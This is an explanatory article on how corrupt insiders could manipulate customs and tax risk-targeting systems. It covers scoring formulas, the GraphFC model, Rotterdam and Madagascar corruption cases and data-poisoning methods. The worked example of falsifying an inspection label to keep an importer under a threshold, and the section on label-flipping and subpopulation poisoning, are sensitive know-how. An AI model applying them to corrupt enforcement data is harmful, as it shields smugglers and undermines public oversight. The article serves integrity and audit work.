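# Insider manipulation of training data in AI systems that select targets for enforcement

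## How a risk-targeting system chooses whom to inspect

A risk-targeting system is software that scores cases and decides or recommends which ones staff examine. Customs agencies use these systems to choose which containers to open, and tax agencies to choose which returns to audit. Many of the newer systems learn from records of past cases, which the agency's own employees write. An employee who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat may therefore be able to protect a chosen importer or taxpayer by corrupting the data, the rules or the model. Such an employee is an insider, a term that covers anyone with legitimate access to the system, its data or its results, including contractors. Most documented cases of manipulation involve written rules, the assignment of cases and the agency's records. The evidence for attacks on trained models comes mainly from machine-learning research.

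Agencies select targets because they cannot inspect everything. In customs, an importer or its broker files a declaration, the form used to bring goods into a country, for each consignment. The World Customs Organization, the intergovernmental body for customs administrations, surveys its members every year. The figures in its *Annual Report 2024-2025*, to which 111 of 186 members contributed, add up to about 870 million import declarations and 511,059 officers, or roughly 1,700 declarations per officer, not counting exports or transit. Nearly 99% of the import declarations arrive electronically, so software can read them before an officer does.

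### One declaration, from filing to training data

A customs declaration lists the importer, the country of origin, the value, weight and quantity of the goods, the customs regime (the legal terms on which they enter) and a product code from the Harmonized System, the international classification of goods. Software turns these entries into features, the facts about a case that a rule or a model can use. Some features come straight from the form, while others, such as the price per kilogram or the importer's past record, have to be calculated. Some are much more useful than others. In *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025), deviation from the usual price and the value per unit influenced the model's findings most, ahead of the volume traded and the country reporting the trade.

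From the features the system computes a score, a number that expresses how risky the case looks. Geourjon, Laporte and colleagues (2012), in *Inspecting less to inspect better*, set out a simple version that Senegal's customs administration was building under the name SAGAR. For each importer, the statisticians divide the number of fraudulent declarations by the number filed. They do the same for each product, country of origin and customs regime, and combine the four rates:

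score = w₁ × importer rate + w₂ × product rate + w₃ × origin rate + w₄ × regime rate

The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each rate counts. A declaration that covers several products takes the score of its riskiest one.

A threshold is the score at which the treatment of a case changes. SAGAR's design put it at 0.01, with stricter lanes at or above that figure and lighter ones below. In most countries the red lane is the route for goods that officers must physically inspect, and the green lane is the route for goods released without inspection. (Senegal uses five colours, and there green still means a check of the papers while blue means immediate release.)

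The agency then assigns the red-lane declaration to an inspector, who opens the container, compares the goods with the form and records "fraud found" or "no fraud found". This result is the case's label. The training data consist of past cases with their features and, where known, their labels. Retraining means fitting the model again on data that include newer cases. In its tests, Senegal's administration calculated the rates over a four-quarter window, applied them to the next quarter, then moved the window forward and calculated them again.

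A made-up example shows how one false entry can change which lane a shipment is sent to. Suppose the four rates have equal weight, and an importer has two recorded frauds in a hundred declarations (0.02), with rates of 0.005 for the product, 0.01 for the country of origin and 0.001 for the regime. The score is 0.009, just under the threshold. A third recorded fraud would raise it to 0.0115 and send the importer's next shipment to a strict lane. An inspector who found that fraud but entered "no fraud found" would keep the shipment out of that lane. Doing this deliberately to influence the model is data poisoning, which means changing training data so that the resulting model errs in a way the attacker wants. The example uses a published formula, but Geourjon and colleagues report no such entry.

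They report that before SAGAR, Senegal relied partly on a scoring system from the private inspection company COTECNA. The results of all inspections were supposed to update its risk profiles in real time, but the exchange of information did not take place. A gap like that makes scores less accurate, but it would also keep a customs officer's false entry from affecting them.

Officers also review the system's output. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), a report from the WCO's Smart Customs Project that the organisation has not formally approved, describes the system as advising the officer, who remains legally responsible for the decision. Officers' feedback can then be used to retrain the model. The report recommends that agencies back this human check with an integrity policy, because the person who validates the output may be biased or corrupt.

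### Written rules, learned models and chance

A written rule is an if-then statement drafted by a person, for instance that every shipment from a blacklisted importer goes to the red lane. A targeting rule set is a collection of such rules that determines, alone or alongside a model, which cases go to inspection. A learned model is instead produced by an algorithm that works through the training data to find the weights or combinations of features that best separate past fraudulent cases from honest ones. An auditor can read a rule, but a large neural network has millions of parameters and no line that explains why a given container was classified as safe to release.

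Geourjon and colleagues found that customs administrations in developing countries seldom updated their targeting rules, which gave fraudsters time to adapt, and that the traditional methods left much to the judgement of officials who might not be honest. In the 1980s, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) experimented with expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules. According to the WCO report, the tax code proved too complex for these systems, their assessments were often inaccurate, and auditors had to step in.

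Most agencies that adopt a model keep their rules, because a score built on past fraud gives no information about an importer with no history, or about a scheme that intelligence officers suspect but have never confirmed. SAGAR's design therefore combined the statistical score with a check on operators, goods or trade routes new to the database, a set of rules for suspicious characteristics, and inspections chosen at random regardless of the score. Too many rules weaken this combination, since each one sends its cases to inspection whatever their score.

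With some inspections chosen at random, traders and unauthorised officials who have worked out the scoring criteria cannot be sure of escaping inspection by avoiding them. Random inspection also provides information that the score would miss. Geourjon and colleagues wanted a significant share of inspections chosen this way because they expected the early violation records to be unreliable. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines the same problem in insurance, where a company establishes fraud only in the claims it investigates. If the company investigates only claims that resemble known fraud, it catches more of that fraud now but learns less about new kinds.

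Senegal's tests give some idea of how a score compares with existing systems. In the first quarter of 2011, the existing systems sent about 5,200 declarations from registered importers to the strict lanes, and 34 of them ended in litigation. SAGAR's score alone would have sent about 2,000, including 28 of the 34. In the second quarter, it would have cut strict inspections from about 4,800 to about 1,400 but caught only 24 of 45 litigated cases. The share of litigated cases caught fell from 82% to 53%, which looks like more than the slight worsening Geourjon and colleagues describe, although the numbers are small and the test left out the new-operator checks, the rules and the random inspections. The test could count only violations that officers had found and pursued.

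### The same cycle for a tax return

When a taxpayer files a return, the agency derives features from the declared income and deductions and from what others report about the taxpayer. International exchanges of financial data have increased the amount of information from others, and *Compliance management*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists audit selection among the uses of these exchanges. A model or a set of rules scores the return. If the score is high enough and the agency has the staff, an examiner opens an audit. The examiner's finding, either extra tax due or no change, is the label. An audit takes much longer than opening a container, so the labels come back slowly.

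AI already helps the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select tax returns, as *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms. The report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A legal commentary on Mondaq distinguishes models that find returns with likely errors or additional tax due from models that help draw a representative sample. Much like random inspections at a port, the sample shows the agency what its targeted audits miss. FedScoop reported that the IRS first piloted AI for this sampling in the 2019 filing season, and GAO later found that the agency had not finished documenting how the models chose returns.

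In 2025, the IRS was still not fully feeding examination results back into its case-selection model, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA recommended a measurement plan for the model that classifies Form 1040, the individual income tax return, and for other models, so that the agency could check their benefits and correct drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. Feeding results back should improve the models, but it would also give examiners' entries more influence over who is audited next, so the reliability of those entries would matter more.

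### GraphFC: learning from few labels

Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023) designed *GraphFC*, a customs model, to work with few labelled cases. In about 40% of the 90 countries they looked at, officers physically inspect fewer than 5% of declarations. Ordinary models trained only on labelled cases lost much of their accuracy once labels covered less than 30% of the data, so GraphFC also learns from uninspected declarations.

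It works in stages. Decision trees first turn the raw fields into combined features, such as a gross weight above 100 kg together with a quantity below five. The program then links declarations that share an importer or a product code, so that the description of one draws on the features of others. In a first round of training, on labelled and unlabelled declarations alike, the model learns to give linked declarations similar numerical descriptions. In a second round it learns from the labels to make two predictions from that description, written s:

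- probability of fraud = σ(r₁ · s + b₁)
- extra revenue from an inspection = r₂ · s + b₂

Here r₁, r₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers fitted in training, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises L = L_cls + αL_rev + λ‖Θ‖², where L_cls is the error in predicting fraud, L_rev is the error in predicting revenue, α sets the balance between the two errors, and the last term penalises large parameter values. The model predicts revenue as well as fraud because an agency with few inspectors would rather open the container that brings in more money. "Fraud" in this work means only undervaluation, which is declaring a price below the true one.

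Singh and colleagues tested the model on import records from three unnamed countries, hiding 95% of the training labels. They measured how much of the fraud in the test period an agency would find by inspecting the highest-scoring 5% of declarations. Their main comparison was with DATE, an earlier deep-learning model that the WCO had released.

| Country | Declarations that were illicit | Fraud found with DATE | Fraud found with GraphFC |
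|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| B | 4.1% | 11.5% | 40.5% |
| C | 8.2% | 24.9% | 28.2% |

The large gain is all in country B, where almost half the importers in the test were absent from the training data. The links between declarations probably helped most there. In country A the main version did slightly worse than DATE, though a variant did better. These figures are also hard to apply to a working port, because the researchers chose the 5% of labels at random, whereas an agency's labels come from the cases its officers thought worth opening.

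GraphFC's data also include a feature for past fraudulent behaviour. An inspection result could therefore be used twice, first as a training label and later as part of a record used to calculate new scores. This is an inference from the design, and Singh and colleagues did not test how false results would affect the system.

Unlike GraphFC, the later paper *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) uses no labels. Its method sorts 100,000 trade records into clusters by value and weight, looks for unusual prices, adds written flags for tactics such as vague descriptions, and merges the results into one priority score. It marked 1,288 shipments as high priority. The supporting evidence is a jump in very large trades in early 2021 that matched a change in US law, which doesn't show how many of the shipments were illegal, and no inspection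 results are given. An insider would have no labels to falsify in a method like this, but could still tamper with the declarations or the written flags.

### How many agencies use them

Full deployment of AI in customs was still uncommon at the last detailed count. WCO (2024) found that 12 of the 116 administrations that answered its Smart Customs Survey had fully deployed AI or machine learning, 43 were developing or piloting it and 45 were considering it. WTO (2022), an earlier joint study with the WCO, reported much wider use, with over half of the members that answered a 2021 survey using connected devices, AI and machine learning. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since "using" can include a pilot. The 2024 figures also cover every use of AI in customs, so the number of administrations that use a learned model to choose inspections may be lower than 12.

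Tax agencies have adopted AI more widely. The share that reported using it rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, with another 24% introducing it, according to the OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025). The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) found that detecting fraud and evasion is the most common use among the more than 50 members of its tax forum, and that risk assessment also accounts for a notable share.

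The IRS had 126 AI projects in its inventory in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 77 of the 126 were still in development. The inventory can omit projects for years. A tool to identify users of IRS systems who might be insider threats began in November 2022 but was not listed until June 2025. Staffing may limit the use of such tools more than technology does. Money (2026) put the loss of audit staff at nearly a third, and FedScoop reported that one official told GAO the agency might shelve a model trained to flag returns, because nobody would be left to do the audits.

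On 13 August 2026 the White House described an AI-powered "detective border" against illegal transshipment, the routing of goods through another country to disguise their origin and avoid tariffs. The tool would compare shipment data with routing histories, check factories' production capacity and companies' ownership, and examine packaging patterns and X-ray images for mismatches with the declaration. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026), a Bloomberg story, uses "deploy" in its headline but reports that the administration is still developing the system. Law360's *White House Aims Customs AI Tool At Chinese Tariff Evasion* also reports that officials are working on it. Labels may be scarce here too, because cases of this kind often take years to build and it is hard to tell a disguised Chinese export from a product that a factory in Vietnam or Mexico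 really made.

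## Which insiders can change what, and why

An insider's job determines what they can change in a risk-targeting system. Inspectors write labels, usually without access to the model. Data scientists can change the model but never see the containers being inspected. Customs cases support most of the entries for inspectors, supervisors and risk analysts in the table below. The other entries are inferences from how agencies build and run these systems.

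| Role | Can alter | Knows | Trace left | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector or auditor | How thorough a check is, and the label | The goods or accounts, and often the client; seldom the model | A signed result, hard to disprove unless someone repeats the check | None, once the client's case arrives on this person's desk |
| Supervisor who reassigns cases | Who handles a case | Staff, workloads and who might take a bribe | Reassignment entries, if the system logs them | A cooperative inspector |
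| Risk analyst who writes rules | Rules, profiles and thresholds; in some agencies, the treatment of single flagged cases | What triggers an inspection | Old versions of the rule, and any written reason | An approver, unless one person may decide alone |
| Database or system administrator | Stored declarations, results and sometimes the logs | Where records sit and who can open them; little about the goods | Access logs, backups that no longer match | Someone who knows which records matter |
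| Data scientist who trains the model | Choice of training cases and features, labels during cleaning, code, model parameters | The whole model and its test results | Code history; a model that nobody can reproduce from the data | Someone to name the client, and usually someone to approve the release |
| Outside contractor | Whatever the contract covers, up to the finished model | Often more about the model than the agency does | Little inside the agency, apart from the product itself | An employee who supplies data or accepts the product |

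Supervisors can steer a case by sending it to a chosen official when the rules call for random or neutral assignment, as happened at the port of Toamasina in Madagascar. An Indonesian customs case concerns changes to a targeting rule set, and a US customs audit dealt with excessive access to systems.

An internal plan from December 2015 describes how Dutch customs divides these jobs at Rotterdam. It accompanies Douane's *Resultaten inventarisatie kritische en risicovolle functies 2015* (2016), a memo on vulnerable posts. Software gives each incoming shipment points for risk. A red score leads to an inspection order and a white one to no action. An orange score goes to a selector, an officer who changes it to red or white and, depending on the points, has to give a reason. About 7 million containers arrived each year, mostly at Rotterdam. The software flagged 1.2 million of them, and about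 15 selectors picked some 55,000 for checks. The plan describes the selectors and the staff who turn intelligence into selection profiles as especially vulnerable, because they could decide alone about shipments containing drugs.

The plan followed the arrest of a selector in April 2015. Dutch News' *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years for pivotal role in Rotterdam* (2017) reported that smugglers paid this officer 7.5% of the value of the drugs let through. The court convicted the officer over two transports totalling 3,400 kg of cocaine, according to NL Times' *Former customs officer gets 14 years for drug trafficking at Rotterdam port* (2017). According to Kassa and Costa's *Corruption as a facilitator of drug trafficking in the port of Rotterdam* (2025), the selector marked a container as cleared, with a note that the bill of lading had been requested and checked, and also passed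 on information about the risk profiles. A second officer came under suspicion in 2016, and customs sources told a newspaper that the two had worked in the same department (NL Times, 2016). If so, a colleague's approval would have been little protection.

In a later case, there was clearer evidence of the false entry. Prosecutors said that an officer had used internal systems to record a container as already checked before its ship reached Rotterdam, according to NL Times' *Customs agent linked to 1,500 kg cocaine bust could get 12 years* (2020). They also linked the officer to another container, which they said was released through the officer's own login while it was still at sea (NL Times' *Arrested customs officer linked to second suspected drug transport* (2019) reports on the hearing). Neither the prosecutors' accounts nor the reports on the selector mention a trained model. They describe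 a false record that moved one container. That record would become poisoned training data only if the agency later trained a model on it.

### How criminals recruit and threaten officials

Kassa and Costa reviewed Dutch court cases and interviewed five experts for the Basel Institute on Governance. They report that traffickers look for staff who carry out risk analyses, read scans or handle sniffer dogs, and that automation has made people with database access more valuable. Traffickers often approach staff through family. Two smugglers reached one customs officer through his wife's brother, and another went to an officer's son, who asked his mother for information about containers. In a third case, a trafficker urged an officer who had left the pre-arrival department to return or find a contact there, and promised €1 million for each successful job. Investigators found a printed list of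 scanning staff at her home. There are also documented cases of people with criminal ties entering police or customs training to make a career inside.

Threats are harder to measure. The head of Rotterdam's seaport police described criminals who repeat an offer of money and then mention where the officer's children go to school. In an analysis of ten port cases, which Kassa and Costa also cite, extreme violence was less prominent. Officials who took the money willingly can later claim they acted under threat, so court files are probably an unreliable record of how many actually did.

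*Organised criminal groups' use of corruption and physical threats against customs officials*, a review from the anti-corruption research centre U4, takes its best figures from a Swedish survey published in 2007. Of the 938 customs officials who responded, 13.4% reported harassment, threats or violence, close to the rates for police officers (12.2%) and prosecutors (14.8%) but well above the 3.2% for tax auditors. The gap suggests that threats are a bigger problem in customs than in tax auditing, though the survey is old, covers one country and included harassment unrelated to releasing goods. In Belgium, a study of 707 customs officials found no significant difference between ranks in how often people had approached them about corruption, so moving a decision up to a manager does not by itself stop criminals from trying to influence it.

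U4 also collects individual incidents. In 2020, unknown attackers kidnapped and killed a customs official in Antigua and Barbuda who was investigating a fraud worth up to $3.3 million. The same year, an Afghan governor said that drug cartels had used weapons to force customs staff to sign illegal documents. A forced signature puts a false entry in the records, just as a bribe does. The review calls much of this evidence anecdotal and outdated.

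Kassa and Costa think better targeting makes bribery more common, since smugglers who cannot slip past a system need someone inside it. One of the law enforcement officials they interviewed said that there is always a corrupt insider. That seems too strong, because by the figures they give from 2019, Rotterdam handled 7.5 million containers a year, scanned 40,000 and opened 6,500, so many smugglers could have got through by luck. The claim is more plausible now for Latin American cargo, all of which the port checks. A 2019 study by Rovers and Moors tested whether more effective enforcers are more susceptible to corruption and could not robustly confirm it. The accounting firm KPMG's *De beheersing van corruptierisico’s door de Douane in de Rotterdamse haven* (2021) left out interviews with convicted officers for lack of time, so its account of methods is based on literature, experts and serving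 staff.

### What the manipulation is for

In all the Rotterdam cases, the aim is to protect a client. An insider can do this by wrongly marking one importer's shipments "safe" while the rest of the system keeps working. Kassa and Costa list a cruder way to protect a client, which is to raise so many false alarms that no inspection capacity remains for the container with the drugs.

An official can extort a business by having it wrongly targeted, or just by threatening to. The World Bank's *Corruption in Customs* describes officials who threaten to apply ambiguous tax laws to traders. An official with enough discretion can do this without changing any data. Where targeting depends on a score, a false fraud label on the trader's record would make the threat more credible.

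To have a rival inspected again and again, an insider has to repeat the same kind of error. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that sends out spam containing a competitor's name until a learning filter discards the competitor's real messages. *There are more corrupt customs officials at Rotterdam port* (Dutch News, 2015) reports a manual version in customs. Sources told a Dutch broadcaster that criminals tip off the authorities about a rival's shipment, or a small one, so that another gets through while inspectors are busy. To target a rival through a score like Senegal's SAGAR, an insider would have to record false frauds as well as order inspections, because an honest inspection that finds nothing does not raise the rival's fraud rate.

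An inspector who wants to hide past corruption might change the one old result that would look suspicious beside new evidence. Making the system less accurate overall might also help, since a shipment it wrongly cleared would stand out less among many other mistakes. This second method is an inference, and no case in the sources shows anyone using it.

Political orders usually concern a group. The World Bank describes politicians who intervene in customs to reward supporters or to harass opponents with excessive audits and delays. In Guatemala in 2015, an international commission accused members of the political elite of belonging to a customs smuggling network, and the president resigned and was arrested. To spare or punish a list of firms, an insider would need to introduce a targeted error that covers the whole list. A government that wanted weak enforcement for everyone could make the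 system less accurate overall, but cutting staff would be easier.

### Poisoning by goal, knowledge and capability

Researchers sort poisoning attacks in a similar way. In an indiscriminate attack the attacker wants the model to err on as many cases as possible. In a targeted attack the errors fall on chosen cases and the rest stay correct. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern, the trigger, so it works for any case to which the attacker can add that pattern. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, express the indiscriminate attack as two nested problems, which in simplified notation are:

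- the agency trains on D′ = D ∪ D_p, where D holds the clean records and D_p the poisoned ones, and obtains the parameters θ* that give the lowest error on D′
- the attacker chooses D_p so that L(V, θ*), the error of the trained model on a separate set V of clean cases, is as high as possible

In a targeted attack, the attacker instead wants errors on a few cases chosen in advance and as few as possible on the rest. An indiscriminate attack usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks. A targeted attack may leave those figures almost unchanged. Of the aims above, an agency is therefore most likely to notice those that require general damage.

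An attacker's knowledge can be white-box (full knowledge of the data and the model), black-box (little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit cases and see the results), or gray-box (anything in between). An agency's data scientist is close to white-box. An inspector who knows the features and sees many scored cases, but doesn't know the parameters, is gray-box. A trader who files declarations and sees which lane they go to is nearly black-box. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* adds knowledge of the cases to be misclassified, which some attacks need. An insider working for a client can get this by asking the client which shipments are coming.

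NIST lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, of the model, of the source code, and of the inputs at the time of use; the ability to query the model; and "label limit", under which the attacker cannot set the labels. To use a backdoor planted through data, an attacker needs control of both the training data and later inputs. In customs, these would normally be controlled by different people, with an insider altering the records and an importer or broker writing the trigger into the declaration. A contractor who does all the training has wider control, but has to keep the model's accuracy high because the agency can test it before accepting it.

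### Where an insider differs from the usual attacker

Most research on targeted poisoning assumes an outsider who can slip examples into the training set but cannot label them. In these clean-label attacks, the attacker calculates small changes to the examples so that training on them causes errors even though their labels are correct. According to NIST, researchers concentrate on this harder problem because label flipping (recording a false outcome while leaving the rest of the case unchanged) is already effective when attackers control the labels. Inspectors do control the labels, so most of this research does not cover their position.

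The closest published match is subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker targets every case that shares certain features. On tabular data such as customs records, the attacker flips labels, needs little knowledge of the model, and needs false records in proportion to the size of the group. One importer's shipments are a small group in a national database. In a made-up database of 100,000 inspected declarations, suppose that 40 belong to one importer and that one inspector handled 20 of them. Those 20 labels are 0.02% of the database but half of the importer's records. Experiments would be needed to show how much falsifying them would change a particular model's predictions.

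Insiders can also spread their manipulation over time. Experiments typically poison a dataset once and train on it, but an employee can add a few false results each year, too few to look odd. With a moving window like SAGAR's, old entries drop out, so the insider would have to keep adding false ones. The scheme would then last only as long as the insider stayed in the post, and the agency would have more chances to catch it. An employee's name is also normally on the entry, whereas an outsider who uploads bad data may remain anonymous.

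The other difference is that an insider may have no reason to attack the model. Rotterdam's selectors could change a container from orange to white themselves. For a single shipment, that was faster and more reliable than corrupting records and waiting for a model to learn from them. Poisoning becomes attractive when the client ships regularly, or when the agency no longer lets staff release single cases.

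### Error, bias and adaptation

Investigators cannot tell from a false label why someone wrote it. At Rotterdam in 2015, the 1.2 million flagged containers came to about 50 an hour for each selector, assuming each worked 1,600 hours a year, although the red ones needed no decision. A tired selector who cleared an orange container with cocaine in it would have left the same record as a bribed one. An innocent explanation would be less likely if the false labels repeatedly favoured one importer, or if haste could not easily explain an entry, such as a release while the ship was still at sea.

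Institutional bias comes from habits or policies that a whole office shares, so there may be no single act to find. A study cited by the World Bank found more tariff evasion among companies owned by Tunisia's then president or the president's relatives than among other companies. Customs officers may have followed orders, taken bribes, or left these firms alone because everyone knew who owned them. In each case, a model trained on the inspection results would learn that the family's firms were low-risk, and the data would not show which explanation was right.

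When traders adapt, labels that were true when officers wrote them can become misleading. Kassa and Costa describe smugglers who responded to tighter checks by moving from fruit shipments to scrap metal, timber and furniture, and by routing cocaine through North and West Africa. A model trained on the old cases would underestimate the risk of the new shipments even if no insider had tampered with the data. The fall in drug seizures at Rotterdam in 2024 and 2025 is harder to interpret. Authorities credit stronger enforcement, and smugglers may have moved elsewhere, but bribed officers recording "no fraud found" would produce the same fall. The amount of cocaine seized went down while the number of intercepted shipments rose slightly, which is more consistent with smugglers adapting by splitting their loads than with officers letting containers through, though both could have happened at once.

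## Steering shipments to chosen inspectors: the port of Toamasina

A single false record rarely shows why an inspector made it, but several years of records can show whether an inspector received the same broker's shipments more often than chance would explain. *Corruption in Customs*, a World Bank study by Cyril Chalendard, Ana Fernandes, Gaël Raballand and Bob Rijkers, found strong signs that staff at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, were steering shipments to chosen inspectors. The study uses customs data from January 2015 to November 2018. It came out as a working paper in 2021 and in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023.

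Customs brought in 48% of Madagascar's tax revenue in 2019, and Toamasina, with about 16 inspectors, collected 78% of non-oil customs revenue. An inspector earned roughly $11,000 a year, 21 times national income per person, plus 5 to 20% of any fines imposed. Inspectors who overlooked a fraud therefore lost their share of the fine, and a bribe had to make up for it. In a 2017 national survey of inspectors, only 23% thought their colleagues acted with integrity, 6% said unethical conduct had consequences, and almost a third reported regular threats from businesses.

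Most importers used a single broker. In a typical half-year, 46 brokers each filed about 173 declarations for 33 importers. Many brokers had worked in customs or hired people who had, and in a small town they mixed socially with the inspectors. Some charged a fixed price per container with the tax included, so they kept whatever they saved on tax.

### Five steps, and where staff could intervene

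A declaration at Toamasina went through five steps.

1. The broker registered it in ASYCUDA, customs software that the UN's trade and development body created and that more than 100 countries' customs agencies use.
2. The customs risk unit and an outside company, GasyNet, analysed the risk. GasyNet's model gave the declaration a score from 1 (very low risk) to 9 (very high) and recommended a lane, such as red or yellow, which here means a check of the papers. For a few doubtful declarations, GasyNet also estimated what the goods were really worth.
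3. ASYCUDA assigned the declaration to an inspector. Under the rules, it had to go to whichever logged-in inspector had the fewest cases waiting. The port manager could then move it to someone else, for instance if the first inspector was ill.
4. The inspector checked the papers and, if necessary, the goods, corrected the declared value, weight or product code, and recorded whether there was fraud. The inspector could also change the lane.
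5. The importer or broker paid, and the goods left the port.

GasyNet dates from 2006, according to Doing Business, with 70% of its capital held by the inspection company SGS and 30% by the state.

The scheme needed participants at the third and fourth steps. IT staff could override the software's choice of inspector, and the port manager could reassign a declaration afterwards. The chosen inspector then had to treat it leniently. Nobody had to change the risk score, even if it was 9, because the inspector was willing to ignore the warning.

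### The excess interaction share

The most direct check would have been to see which inspector had the shortest queue when each declaration was registered. The economists compared shares instead, because the system did not log when each inspector was connected or exactly when it assigned each declaration.

A fast inspector clears the queue sooner and so receives more declarations. The rule takes no account of who the broker is, however, so an inspector who handles 8% of all declarations should handle about 8% of each broker's. For a given half-year, this gives three quantities:

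- expected share: p = declarations the inspector handled ÷ all declarations at the port
- actual share: S = x ÷ n, where the broker filed n declarations and the inspector handled x of them
- excess interaction share: ES = S − p

Some excess will arise by luck. If assignment follows the rule, each of the broker's n declarations has probability p of reaching this inspector, and the number that do so follows a binomial distribution:

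P(x) = [n! ÷ (x!(n − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Suppose a hypothetical broker files 173 declarations at a port with 16 equally productive inspectors. Each inspector has p = 1/16, or 0.0625, and can expect about 11 of the declarations. By the formula, an inspector would receive 19 or fewer more than 99% of the time. An inspector who received 40 would have an actual share of 0.23 and an excess interaction share of about 0.17. The probability of receiving that many by chance is far below one in a billion.

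In the real data, p is only an estimate of an inspector's productivity, so the economists added simulations. They calculated a range of plausible productivities for the inspectors and drew 1,000 sets of values from it. For each set, they simulated the assignment of every broker's declarations 10,000 times and checked whether the real count for each pairing of inspector and broker was above the 99th percentile of the simulated counts. They treated a pairing as significant only if it passed this check in at least 99% of the 1,000 sets. This strictness matters because a simple 1% test would flag up to seven of the about 690 possible pairings in a half-year by luck.

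On average, 23 inspector-broker pairings per half-year met the cut-off, involving 10 of the 16 inspectors and 14 of the 45 brokers. They covered 4,661 of the 45,058 declarations filed between January 2015 and 17 November 2017, or 10.3%. A second method, which allowed for working days and types of goods, gave 10.1%. An earlier draft of the study, *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2020), used a different cut-off and reported 9.7%.

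The economists also ran placebo tests on two groups of imports for which nobody had much reason to want a particular inspector. A sound method should find almost nothing in these groups. The test found no excess pairings among 4,693 tax-exempt declarations and flagged 1% of 12,181 declarations from trusted traders, whose goods the inspectors did not examine. An unintended quirk in the assignment software would probably have affected these declarations too.

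### Who did the steering

Most of the excess was already present in ASYCUDA's initial assignments. In those, 9.9% of declarations were in significant pairings, and the port manager's changes raised the figure only to 10.3%. The evidence therefore points mainly to the IT department. An outside auditor reported that staff were using the system's administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year would be normal, and that long queues formed outside the office of the head of IT, who had no obvious reason to receive visitors.

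The data provide less clear evidence against the port manager. The manager reassigned about 7% of declarations that had first gone to an ordinary inspector, but only 3% of those that had gone to an inspector the broker was already seeing too often. We would expect this pattern if the manager were protecting the scheme. But only about 6% of all reassignments moved a declaration from an ordinary inspector to a favoured one. When the economists presented their first results, the manager acknowledged that manipulation of assignments was common.

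Inspectors had noticed as well. One told the economists, "I never get the good declarations". Another had worked at the port for seven months without handling a declaration from certain brokers.

### How inspectors treated the steered shipments

Steered declarations were riskier than others before any inspector saw them. The table compares simple pre-reform averages for declarations in significant pairings with those for the rest.

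| | In significant pairings | Other declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (1 to 9) | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Tax rate | 36% | 30% |
| GasyNet issued an estimate of the value | 21% | 8% |
| Potential tax above $20,000 | 50% | 26% |
| Inspector recorded fraud | 13% | 8% |
| Typical time to assessment | 21 hours | 20 hours |

The last two rows show that inspectors recorded more fraud in the steered declarations and took slightly longer over them. This is consistent with a scheme, because these shipments were much more suspicious to begin with and honest inspectors would have found even more fraud in them. The economists therefore used a regression to compare similar declarations. It accounts for the risk score, tax rate, lane, type of goods, country and month, as well as the usual behaviour of each inspector and broker. The result roughly measures whether an inspector is more lenient with a favoured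 broker than with others, and whether that broker gets the same leniency from other inspectors.

After these adjustments, a 0.10 increase in the excess interaction share was associated with clearance that took about 20% less time, or roughly four hours less. Inspectors were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, a large difference given the usual rate of 8%, and they raised the declared value and the tax due by less.

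The average excess interaction share in the significant pairings was 0.11, which corresponds to a drop of about three percentage points in recorded fraud. Applied to 4,661 declarations, that drop gives a rough estimate of 140 missing fraud records in almost three years, compared with about 3,800 that inspectors entered. The estimate is calculated from the published figures, and the economists do not report it themselves.

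The port manager's reassignments provide a small separate test. In roughly 120 cases, the manager moved a declaration from a favoured inspector to an ordinary one. The new inspectors recorded fraud almost 10 percentage points more often than in comparable declarations that were not reassigned. Declarations moved from ordinary inspectors to favoured ones showed no such increase.

The effect of excess pairing hardly changed when the economists added the number of past dealings between inspector and broker to the regression. Past dealings could matter because an inspector who knows a broker well may need less time to check the papers and may have learned to trust that broker. The effect also changed little when they allowed for inspectors' workload or left out declarations filed at night and on weekends. The regression already controls for each inspector's usual performance, so the effect should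 not come from IT staff taking bribes to send shipments to honest inspectors who were bad at spotting fraud, since those inspectors would be just as bad with everyone's shipments.

The finding on speed is the most solid, since it held in every variation the economists tried. The finding on lost tax is weaker because it was no longer statistically significant when they replaced the size of the excess with a yes-or-no indicator, or when they dropped the five brokers with the most excess pairings.

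### What the scheme cost

To estimate the cost, the economists worked out how much tax each declaration should have produced, given its weight and a reference price for the goods, and measured how the shortfall grew with the excess interaction share. The tax that customs would have collected without the scheme is then:

tax without the scheme = tax paid × e^(β × ES)

The preferred value for β is 2.085. With the average excess of 0.11, the multiplier is about 1.26, so without steering, a steered declaration would have brought in 26% more tax, or $2,962 on top of the $11,423 actually paid. Revenue across all declarations would have been 3% higher.

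The 26% is the highest of five estimates. It uses prices reported by the exporting countries and container weights measured at the port. When the economists instead used the median price that Malagasy importers declared for the same goods, and accepted the declared weights, the estimated gain fell to 8% per steered declaration and 0.9% overall. They consider this lower estimate too cautious because the median is itself too low if most importers understate their prices. Their argument is reasonable, but the range is wide, and all five estimates leave out tax lost through other kinds of corruption.

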